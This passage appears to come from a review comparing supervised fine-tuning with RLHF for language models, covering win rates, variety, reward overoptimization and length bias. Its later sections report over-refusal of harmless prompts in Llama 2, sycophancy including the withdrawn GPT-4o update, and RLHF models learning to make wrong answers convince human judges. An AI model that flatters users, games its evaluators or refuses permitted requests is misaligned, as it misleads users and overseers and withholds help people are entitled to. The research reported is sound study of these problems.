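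Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of demonstrations raised the SFT model's reward-model score by about 0.13. If this trend continued, the extra demonstrations would raise the score by 0.19. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the new SFT model would then beat the old one about 55% of the time:

| Use of the extra 2,700 hours | Win rate over the original SFT model |
| --- | --- |
| More demonstrations (estimate) | 55% |
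| Comparisons, then reinforcement learning | 58% |
| Comparisons, then best-of-64 sampling | 68% |

By this estimate, reinforcement learning was only slightly better than more demonstrations would have been, though best-of-64 was clearly better. The estimate extends a trend beyond the amount of data the researchers had, and the trend is based on a reward model's scores instead of people's choices. Best-of-64 also takes more computation for every answer, because the model has to research each question 64 times.

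AlpacaFarm's results are more favorable to comparisons. SFT on 52,000 demonstrations had a slightly lower human win rate than SFT on 10,000, while 10,000 comparisons, which cost $3,000, raised the win rate by 11 points. But all the demonstrations came from one model, so the additional 42,000 may have taught the SFT model little new. More demonstrations from better writers could have a different effect.

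The kind of demonstrations may matter more than the number. Besides the FLAN model, Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on T0, another public collection of language tasks. Both models trained on about a million examples. The SFT baseline, whose demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts, beat the FLAN model 70% of the time and the T0 model 73% of the time. InstructGPT beat the baseline by about the same margin.

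Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the types of task. The public collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Replacing demonstrations that poorly match users' tasks could therefore help a developer about as much as adding RLHF.

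For the 175-billion-parameter models, RLHF also took more computation than SFT, at 60 petaflop/s-days compared with 4.9. Both figures are small next to the 3,640 petaflop/s-days OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3, so the extra computation was not a strong reason for a large developer to stop at SFT.

### The argument over ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in early 2023 AI safety researchers debated how much of its success was due to RLHF. Paul Christiano, a co-author of both the summarization and InstructGPT papers, argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially because imitation worked nearly as well. He pointed to two earlier OpenAI models, text-davinci-002, which used supervised training, and text-davinci-003, which used RLHF. From the comparisons he had seen, he thought the improvement was real but modest. He expected ChatGPT would have had much the same effect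 if OpenAI had trained it by SFT on good conversations.

Oliver Habryka, who leads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, disagreed. He considered RLHF the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so the most likely reason for ChatGPT's success. He also argued that RLHF is more flexible because it would be hard, for example, to write demonstrations that reliably teach a chatbot to avoid controversial statements.

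Other people argued both sides. One had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002 with unimpressive results, and found ChatGPT much better at conversation on the day it came out. Another thought that most of the excitement came from the free, convenient chat interface, and that a model built with imitation and clever prompts would have impressed journalists and investors about as much.

Dubois and colleagues write that some people questioned the importance of reinforcement learning when they learned that only text-davinci-003 had used it, since text-davinci-002 already worked very well. But comparing these two models isn't a clean test of SFT against RLHF, for several reasons.

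OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on human writing as well as model answers that human reviewers had rated highly, so it had already benefited from people's judgments. Text-davinci-003 went through SFT on human demonstrations before reinforcement learning, and perhaps also the same training on highly rated answers. OpenAI used the best data available when it trained each model, so the two may have learned from different data, possibly even in pretraining. A difference between them could come from any of these changes, and the effect of RLHF could be larger than a small difference suggests if another change made the model worse.

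AlpacaFarm includes a more controlled version of this comparison. Additional SFT on the preferred answers, which resembles the method behind text-davinci-002, had a win rate of 38%, compared with 55% for RLHF. Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF would beat the other method about two-thirds of the time. But OpenAI probably selected its highly rated answers more strictly than AlpacaFarm, which kept the better of two, so the gap between the OpenAI models may have been smaller.

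The human evaluations support part of each position. Christiano's view fits AlpacaFarm, where SFT produced most of the improvement over the base model, but it fits InstructGPT less well, where labelers chose the RLHF model's answer almost three times as often as a carefully trained SFT model's. Habryka was right that RLHF made a noticeable difference, but attributing most of the improvement over GPT-3 to RLHF ignores how much SFT had already contributed. None of the studies can show how many people would have used a version of ChatGPT trained only by SFT.

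### Recent studies and the older results

Recent studies that compare the methods have tended to use measures other than human judgment. In 2025, Swamy and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge summaries, and in 2026 Li used maths problems with known answers. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked human readers to judge prose, but every version of ChatGPT they fine-tuned had already been through RLHF. None of these studies had people compare a current model after SFT with the same model after RLHF.

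The older results may not apply to current models. Their SFT baselines were trained on text written by Reddit users, contractors or a single early model, while a recent recipe such as Amazon's uses millions of examples, many of them written by much stronger models. Better demonstrations could leave RLHF with less to improve, but developers now also have better reward models and more experience with reinforcement learning, which could increase RLHF's advantage.

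In the table, "estimate" marks a figure that comes from the Bradley-Terry calculation instead of a direct comparison:

| Study | Human judges | RLHF's win rate over SFT | Results against other opponents | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Trained labelers | 67% (estimate, with an SFT model ten times larger) | Reddit posters: RLHF 61%, SFT 43% | RLHF summaries were longer, and the posters were a weak standard |
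| Nakano and colleagues | Trained contractors | 58% | Demonstrators: best-of-64 56% | The model had 64 attempts and each demonstrator had one |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Contractors, including some who supplied no training data | 73% | GPT-3: RLHF 85%, or 71% with examples in GPT-3's prompt | The baseline and the RLHF model came from different SFT runs |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Crowd workers | Not tested against the writers | Hired writers: RLHF 56% and 51% | The questions were easy |
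| Dubois and colleagues | Selected crowd workers | 61% (estimate) | Text-davinci-003: RLHF 55%, best-of-1024 51%, SFT 44% | RLHF answers were more than twice as long |

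## The worst answers, the best answers and variety

In the 2023 debate over ChatGPT, one participant guessed that SFT and RLHF differ only modestly in how well they produce good answers, and more in how well they avoid bad ones. This could explain why people disagreed about RLHF. Companies decide whether to release a product largely by whether they can stop it from doing things they don't want, so RLHF could matter a great deal to them even if it did little for the typical answer.

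Another participant replied that this depends on the use. Someone who asks ChatGPT for five answers and keeps the best can ignore the other four, and in many other cases a person or program can filter the results.

The benefit of removing bad answers depends on whether the user takes a single answer or picks the best of several. In the earlier normal-distribution example, a penalty that removed nearly all the bad answers raised the average quality of a single answer by 0.27. It would raise the average quality of the best of five by only about 0.1, because the best of five is rarely bad even without the penalty.

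RLHF might also make a model's answers more alike, which would hurt people who choose among several. Suppose it raises mean quality from 0 to 0.7 but cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.4. The table gives the average quality of the best answer:

| Number of answers | SFT model | Narrower RLHF model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.45 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.70 |

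The narrower model almost never writes an answer that scores below −1, so a company with a public chatbot would prefer it. Someone who keeps the best of five answers would do equally well with either model, and someone who keeps the best of 100 would do better with the SFT model.

### Meta's evidence on the worst answers

Meta's claim that RLHF progressively removes the worst answers is based on a plot of reward-model scores. The whole distribution of scores shifts higher from the SFT models through successive RLHF versions, so the plot is as much evidence of better typical answers as of fewer terrible ones.

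Touvron and colleagues at Meta studied the worst answers more directly by comparing two intermediate versions of Llama 2-Chat, one trained with adversarial prompts in its RLHF stage and one without. Adding these prompts reduced the number of very low safety scores, while helpfulness scores stayed about the same. The researchers also gave an early SFT version and the latest RLHF version a request for a scam email asking for $10,000. The SFT version wrote a plea from a stranded robbery victim, and the RLHF version refused.

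A second experiment kept about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and varied the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. As the safety data increased, the lowest safety scores gradually disappeared, and the average helpfulness score again held steady.

Neither experiment compares SFT with RLHF. Both models in the first had been through RLHF. Touvron and colleagues say the second varied the data in the RLHF stage, but they trained its six models from the pretrained model using their SFT procedure. The thinner tail may therefore be due more to the right prompts and examples than to reinforcement learning.

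The extra safety data also made the model refuse more harmless requests, which is a different kind of bad answer. These refusals were rare on ordinary prompts, at about 0.05%, but much more common on 210 prompts that Meta chose because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. A safety score doesn't count these refusals as failures.

A more serious weakness is that the scores come from Meta's own reward models, the kind of model RLHF trains the assistant to score well on. If a reward model gives a bad answer a high score, training won't discourage that answer, and the plot won't reveal the error. Meta's safety reward model often made this mistake. At the cutoff Touvron and colleagues used to flag unsafe answers, it caught only 55% of them on a test set. A plot with almost nothing near zero could still have many unsafe answers further up the scale.

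The reward models were much better at recognizing large differences in quality than small ones. This table shows how often each agreed with annotators on its own kind of test comparison:

| Annotators' rating of the preferred answer | Safety reward model | Helpfulness reward model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
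| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

This gives some support to the guess from the ChatGPT debate. A reward model like this should separate a terrible answer from a decent one more accurately than a good answer from a slightly better one. But an excellent answer can also be significantly better than a mediocre one, so the table doesn't show that the reward models were unable to tell excellent answers from mediocre ones.

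### Judges other than the reward model

Touvron and colleagues checked their reward models against other judges. Three annotators graded answers from 1 to 7, and the reward scores matched these grades well overall. With GPT-4 as the judge, the latest Llama 2-Chat won more than 60% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, a smaller lead than it had under Meta's own reward models. The general improvement was therefore probably real, but these checks provide little evidence about the worst few percent of answers.

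Meta's closest human test of the worst answers was red teaming, in which testers try to provoke unsafe answers. At first, each tester found an average of 1.8 successful prompts per hour for the 7-billion-parameter model. After several rounds of testing and further training, each found 0.45. On an automatic test, the share of toxic answers fell from 24.6% for the largest pretrained model to 0.01% for its chat version. Both improvements are large, but they combine the effects of SFT, RLHF and other safety training.

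Researchers could isolate the effect of RLHF by sampling many answers to each prompt from an SFT model and from the RLHF model trained from it. People who had supplied no training data would grade the answers, and the researchers would compare the worst 5% from each model.

There is better human evidence about the best answers. In OpenAI's summarization study, labelers gave the top mark to more than twice as many summaries from the RLHF model as from the SFT model of the same size. So RLHF did much more than remove failures, at least for short summaries. Removing the worst answers may still be the larger benefit in safety, because one bad answer can do a lot of damage and making a good answer slightly better helps little.

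### Better summaries that all look alike

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured quality and variety in the same models. They compared SFT, best-of-16 sampling and RLHF, using versions of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. For summarization, they trained the models on Reddit posts and tested them on other Reddit posts and on news articles. For instruction following, they tested the AlpacaFarm models on three sets of instructions: one like the training data, one more varied, and one in which each instruction had several steps, such as summarizing the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today.

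GPT-4 compared the models' answers with reference answers, and RLHF did better than SFT on every test set. Best-of-16 did best on summaries, and RLHF did best on instructions. All three methods did worse on news than on Reddit, by about the same amount. On the multi-step instructions, RLHF lost much less quality than SFT.

Kirk and colleagues also had people judge a small sample of the summaries, with 25 posts or articles per test set and two labelers for each comparison. The win rates are against the reference summaries:

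| Test set and model | GPT-4's judgment | People's judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit, SFT | 40% | 40% |
| Reddit, RLHF | 40% | 48% |
| News, SFT | 8% | 30% |
| News, RLHF | 24% | 30% |

On news, RLHF had a large advantage according to GPT-4's judgments but none according to human judgments. The sample is too small to conclude much from either set, but the evidence that RLHF produces better news summaries depends heavily on GPT-4's judgments.

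To measure variety, the researchers sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1. They used one score for differences in wording, one for differences in meaning, and one for how often summaries contradicted each other. RLHF greatly reduced the first two in the LLaMA models and left the third about the same. They give exact figures for a second set of summarizers, built on Meta's older OPT models. The figures below are for the largest, with 6.7 billion parameters, and higher scores mean more variety:

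| Measure | Same post, SFT | Same post, RLHF | Different posts, SFT | Different posts, RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Meaning | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Contradiction | 0.06 | −1.54 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The RLHF model wrote nearly the same summary of a post every time, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's. In the LLaMA model and most of the smaller OPT models, however, RLHF also made summaries of different posts somewhat more alike. Kirk and colleagues consider this the first rigorous evidence that RLHF pushes a model towards one style whatever the prompt. Best-of-16 had little or no such effect, so using a reward model doesn't by itself make answers to different prompts alike.

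How much this loss matters depends on what was lost. Some of the variety RLHF removed was probably mistakes, since a summary that invents a detail makes a set of 16 more varied but less useful. A Reddit post also has a limited number of good one-sentence summaries. The researchers found no meaningful loss of variety in the instruction-following models, where variety would be more useful, but they suspect that their measures work poorly on long answers.

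They also tried to recover the lost variety by raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 1, but the summaries generally got worse and less varied. In theory, a larger penalty should have helped, because it keeps the ideal RLHF model closer to the SFT model. They don't explain the result, but it suggests that the narrowing comes partly from the training process and not only from its objective.

### Facts, poems and temperature

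For some prompts, giving the same answer every time is an improvement. Touvron and colleagues sampled 25 answers to each of ten factual and ten creative prompts, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5. Later RLHF versions more consistently gave the same answer to a factual question, such as what a country's capital is, even at high temperatures. When asked for a poem, they still gave more varied answers as the temperature rose, much as the SFT model did.

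That would be close to ideal behavior, but ten creative prompts are a small test. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) describes "attractor states" in aligned Llama 2 models, where outputs cluster around a few possibilities. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) studied 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models and found that successive versions of GPT-3 became less able to write as different authors. Those versions differed in more than RLHF, so we can't be confident that RLHF caused the trend.

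Raising the temperature increases variety to some extent. When Meta sampled between 10 and 100 answers from an RLHF version and kept the one with the highest score, temperatures of 1.2 to 1.3 worked best. But a commenter in the online discussion *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that a higher temperature alone can't restore what a model has lost. The commenter also attributed almost all the changes that critics had noticed to SFT rather than RLHF. Kirk's results for summaries count against the second claim, since the SFT models' output was still far more varied than that of the RLHF models trained from them.

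Kirk and colleagues suggest that SFT may be the better choice for people who want many different outputs, such as story ideas or test prompts for finding a model's weaknesses. They suggest the same for people who plan to sample many answers and keep only the best.

### Many attempts at one problem

On maths and programming problems, a program can check every attempt, so researchers can measure exactly how often the best of several attempts succeeds. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a model solves problem $x$ with probability $p_x$ on each attempt, then

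$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_x\left[1-(1-p_x)^k\right].$$

These studies use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards rather than human preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about RLHF. But both methods make high-scoring answers more likely.

Suppose a model has two ways of solving maths problems. The first always works on 90% of problems and never on the others, and the second works only on the other 10%. The starting model uses the second approach 5% of the time. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to use the first approach every time:

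| Attempts per problem | Starting model | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 86.0% | 90% |
| 10 | 94.0% | 90% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90% |

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) builds a general theory from this kind of picture, in which a model draws one of several strategies at random. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) With many attempts, the result depends mainly on the hardest problems, where a rarely used strategy may be the only one that works. The loss at large $k$ then results from the same change that produces the gain at $k = 1$. But training in this picture only changes how often the model uses each strategy. A real model might also get better at carrying one out, which could improve its results at every $k$.

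Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this crossover in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared publicly available reinforcement-trained models with their starting models on maths, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

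Lucky guesses could have produced this result, since a wrong argument sometimes ends in the right number. To check, Yue and colleagues read the models' solutions to the hardest school-level maths problems they had solved, those with success rates below 5%. The starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The crossover also appeared on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

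Their results for individual problems only partly support the idea that this training removes the worst outcomes. On Minerva, it reduced the number of problems that a 7-billion-parameter model solved only 10% or 20% of the time and increased the number it solved nearly always. But it also increased the number the model never solved. The trained model gave fewer wrong answers overall, but a user with a problem it could no longer solve would have done better to sample the starting model many times.

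Less random output explains only part of the loss. *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) cites several studies in which the entropy of a model's outputs fell during this kind of training, especially early on, making it harder for the model to find new solutions later. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's. Its pass@k improved slightly, but the starting model still did better. With a small KL penalty, the trained model's success rate was about the same on one attempt but much lower at 128.

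SFT had the opposite effect when the demonstrations came from a stronger model. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written-out reasoning beat its starting model however many attempts the two were allowed. This fits the earlier point that SFT can teach a model answers it would never have found by itself, though the developer needs a better source of demonstrations.

Others have disputed the conclusion that reinforcement learning only makes better use of what a model can already do. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) cites conflicting results, including significant gains that Chen and colleagues found with as many as 1,024 attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can extend a model's abilities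 beyond those it started with.

The most detailed reply mostly supports Yue's side. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 reinforcement-trained models with the reasoning models they started from, most of which had already learned from a stronger model's solutions. The comparison is therefore fairly close to SFT against SFT plus reinforcement learning. Yang divided each model's gain on a single attempt into three parts. On physics problems, with the token limit used in each model's training, the averages were:

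| Source of the gain | Average change in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Finishing within the token limit more often | 1.7 |
| Being right more often after finishing | 2.6 |
| Solving problems the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts (minus the reverse) | 0.3 |

The last part was at most 2.1 points on each of the four test sets. Of 144 physics problems only the trained model had solved, about five held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. The trained model therefore improved mostly by failing less often on problems the starting model could already solve, which is close to what the participant in the ChatGPT debate had guessed about RLHF.

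These results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters and might change with longer training. Yang cites a study by Liu and colleagues (2025) in which prolonged reinforcement learning expanded the set of problems a model could solve. The crossover is well supported for particular models and training recipes, but it doesn't establish a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve.

### Why answers converge

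When answers have no checkable result, people's preferences can themselves reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different team from the chess researchers, that annotators tend to favor typical answers. Between two equally correct answers, they more often choose the one to which a base model assigns a higher probability.

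The formula for the ideal RLHF model shows how a slight bias of this kind can grow. Suppose the reward for an answer is its true quality $q$ plus a small bonus for being typical, $\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Substituting this reward into the formula gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{q(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model uses two equally good openings for a wedding toast, one 60% of the time and the other 40%. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, people would choose the more common opening in only 51% of comparisons. With $\beta$ at 0.02, that slight preference would lead the ideal RLHF model to use it 92% of the time. Without the bias, the split would stay at 60 to 40.

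Collecting more comparisons wouldn't fix this, because even a perfectly accurate reward model would learn the bias. The bias could also make different companies' models more alike, if their annotators all prefer typical answers and their starting models learned from much the same text.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that individual models often reuse certain character names, such as Elara in stories by Google's Gemma, and that different models tend to give similar answers to open-ended questions. It also summarizes a study by Liu that traced the loss of variety to training on preferences. In that study, SFT preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After alignment, all the sampled answers had essentially the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. Some of that agreement is desirable because many of those questions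 have one right answer.

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that win rates and pass@k, two common measures of quality, reward good answers even if they are all the same. For example, a model that told every user the same excellent joke could win nearly all its comparisons.

SFT doesn't guarantee the right amount of variety either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that a model's output can be more uniform or more varied than the text it is supposed to match, depending on the model and dataset. Fine-tuning could reduce the mismatch in both cases. A practical example is the versions of ChatGPT fine-tuned on novelists' books, which lost the chatbot's usual voice.

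## When human approval and quality come apart

RLHF rewards a model for predicted human approval, so when its win rate rises, its answers may be better, or they may only appeal more to the people judging them. For example, if labelers have a minute to choose between two programs and can't run either, a model could win more often by writing tidier code with just as many bugs.

### How quality rises and then falls

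To measure the difference between approval and quality, researchers need a standard of quality that the training doesn't use. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, and then optimized a language model against each one.

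At first, the smaller reward model's score and the gold score rose together. Later the smaller model's score kept rising while the gold score leveled off and fell, which researchers call overoptimization. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

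The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods. Roughly, $a$ reflects how fast quality improves at first, and $b$ reflects how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Quality peaks at $d = a/2b$ for best-of-n and at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning. With made-up values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, best-of-n would peak after about 1,400 draws, and drawing more answers beyond that would make the chosen one worse.

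Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results from up to 1,000 draws, and it still fit when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimization but reached its peak gold score at almost the same divergence, so it didn't exploit the reward model any faster.

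Removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 win rates replace gold scores.

Gao and colleagues had no simple rule for how the amount of comparison data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the quality of answers has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, they prove that in a simplified setting the average gain in quality is at most

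$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and reveal nothing about any others. The best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. With $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the data limit by only 38%. The formula also suggests how far to train. Once $K$ passes the logarithm of the data, further optimization can't help and may do harm.

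The proof doesn't strictly apply to real reward models, because they learn about answers they haven't seen. But the same square-root pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold scores, so like Gao's results, these show how far a small model's scores differ from a large model's, not from people's judgments.

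Developers can stop training earlier, collect comparisons of the newest answers, or use several reward models and distrust scores when the models disagree. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which such ensembles, or deliberately pessimistic scores, reduced overoptimization. SFT on human demonstrations has no reward to overoptimize, but SFT on answers chosen by a reward model does, because picking the highest-scoring answers is best-of-n sampling.

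### How much of the gain is length

Length is the easiest distortion to measure. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. They sorted the answers into groups of similar length and compared the SFT and RLHF models' reward scores within each group. Any gain that remained could not come from writing longer answers. They also ran PPO with no reward model at all, using a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length:

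| Comparisons | Average tokens, SFT to RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate over SFT, ordinary RLHF | Win rate over SFT, length reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT (human judgments) | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange (user votes) | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (conversations by models) | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from comparisons. These win rates come from model judges, which may prefer long answers, but such a preference can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT questions, the length-trained model's answers averaged only 118 tokens, while choosing the longest of eight SFT answers gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of just 48%. Removing the KL penalty made the length-trained model's answers longer but lowered its win rate to 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect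 that the penalty keeps the model from adding words in easy ways, such as repetition, so it has to add description instead.

The 2% figure is less certain than it looks because the SFT and RLHF models' WebGPT answers overlapped so little in length that few groups contained answers from both. With a higher KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the share of the gain not due to length was still only 15%.

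Several changes to training helped. Rescaling the rewards on WebGPT cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128, and the shorter answers still won 49% of their comparisons with ordinary RLHF answers, so most of the extra length had added almost nothing to the win rate. But on RLCD the same change lowered the win rate to 41%, and none of the changes worked in every setting.

Fixing the reward model was also difficult. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT comparisons so that longer answers did not win more often, the correlation between length and reward disappeared, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. This reward model had apparently learned little besides length. A form of data augmentation did better, halving the correlation without reducing accuracy.

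Length-controlled evaluation is the usual reply to this criticism, and it shows that length doesn't explain all of RLHF's advantage. In OpenAI's summarization study, about two-thirds of the advantage over SFT remained after correcting for length. Length was a larger problem for the weak reward models publicly available in 2023. But correcting for length doesn't necessarily prevent overoptimization. In the study of DPO-like methods, adding a length correction to the training objective didn't stop quality from falling and may have made the fall worse.

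SFT copies its demonstrators' typical length, good or bad, but has no incentive to go beyond it.

### Agreeing with the user

People also tend to like answers that agree with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that an answer was more likely to win a human comparison if it matched the user's views. People sometimes chose a well-written answer that endorsed the user's mistake over a correct one, and reward models sometimes scored such answers higher. All five AI assistants they tested tended to agree with users at the expense of the truth, which is called sycophancy.

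A small bias of this kind can grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens, using the formula for the ideal RLHF model. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing with a false belief by the ratio

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{the answer agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{the answer corrects the user}]}.$$

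Both averages are over the starting model's answers. Because of the exponential, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can affect the average more than the typical ones do. Suppose corrections always score 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is charming, scores 3. Corrections then have the higher average score, 1 compared with 0.3. If the starting model agrees with the user's mistake 20% of the time, the ideal RLHF model does so 17% of the time with $\beta = 2$, 21% with $\beta = 1$ and 58% with $\beta = 0.5$. The same reward model therefore makes sycophancy slightly rarer under light training (large $\beta$) and far more common under heavy training (small $\beta$).

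Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward for answers that agree with a false belief by just enough to stop such agreement from increasing. In the example with $\beta = 0.5$, a penalty of 0.86 would hold the rate of agreement at 20%. The method requires a reliable way to detect both false beliefs and agreement with them, and it leaves the model as sycophantic as it was before RLHF.

How sycophantic a model is before RLHF depends on its pretraining and SFT. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, including base, SFT, DPO and final versions. They put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how much it shifted the model's probabilities. Every base model deferred to such claims, and did so more when the claim came from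 a professor than from an unreliable person. In a second test, they objected after the model answered, without giving a reason or an alternative. The base models mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model, including those that had been through SFT only, gave up correct answers more often than its base model did.

SFT models also back down when users object, so preference training can't be the only cause. Public demonstration sets often include answers written by other chatbots, and SFT models may have learned to back down from these. Findings also differ on which stage contributes most. Yao and colleagues cite one study in which giving in to objections grew mainly at the preference stage, and another in which RLHF did not change agreement with users' opinions.

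Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, object that this research doesn't examine how people perceive the answers, even though flattery depends on perception. This objection matters for the first of Yao's tests, because a sensible person would give some weight to a professor's opinion. It matters less when a model abandons a correct answer because the user sounds doubtful.

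### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on April 25, changed the model's standing instructions two days later and began restoring the previous version on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of why an update made a model more sycophantic. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". If that is right, reinforcement learning can restrain or increase sycophancy, depending on what it rewards.

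Before release, automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because of the users' response. The company later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when user ratings are good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its training methods to steer the model away from flattery.

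This is strong evidence that user approval can mislead a developer, but it isn't a clean test of RLHF. The update combined several changes, and the ratings came from users during their own conversations, who may want agreement more than a paid labeler would.

### Wrong answers that convince the judges

People can spot flattery if they look for it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied a problem that is harder to spot, in which RLHF makes wrong answers look right.

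One task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and a person had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. The other task was competitive programming, where people had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. The researchers hired 35 people with reading experience and 10 students who knew Python. Each judged answers from a 7-billion-parameter SFT model and from the same model after PPO, without knowing which model wrote each one.

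For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chat comparisons. For programming, a program rewarded code that passed the problem's two simplest tests. They chose this rule because their judges mostly wrote a few simple tests, and it matched the judges' verdicts nearly as well as the judges matched one another.

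| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general chat reward | +9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, the judges ended up less accurate than a coin flip. Approval there rose much less than the acceptance of wrong answers, so the judges were probably also rejecting more correct answers.

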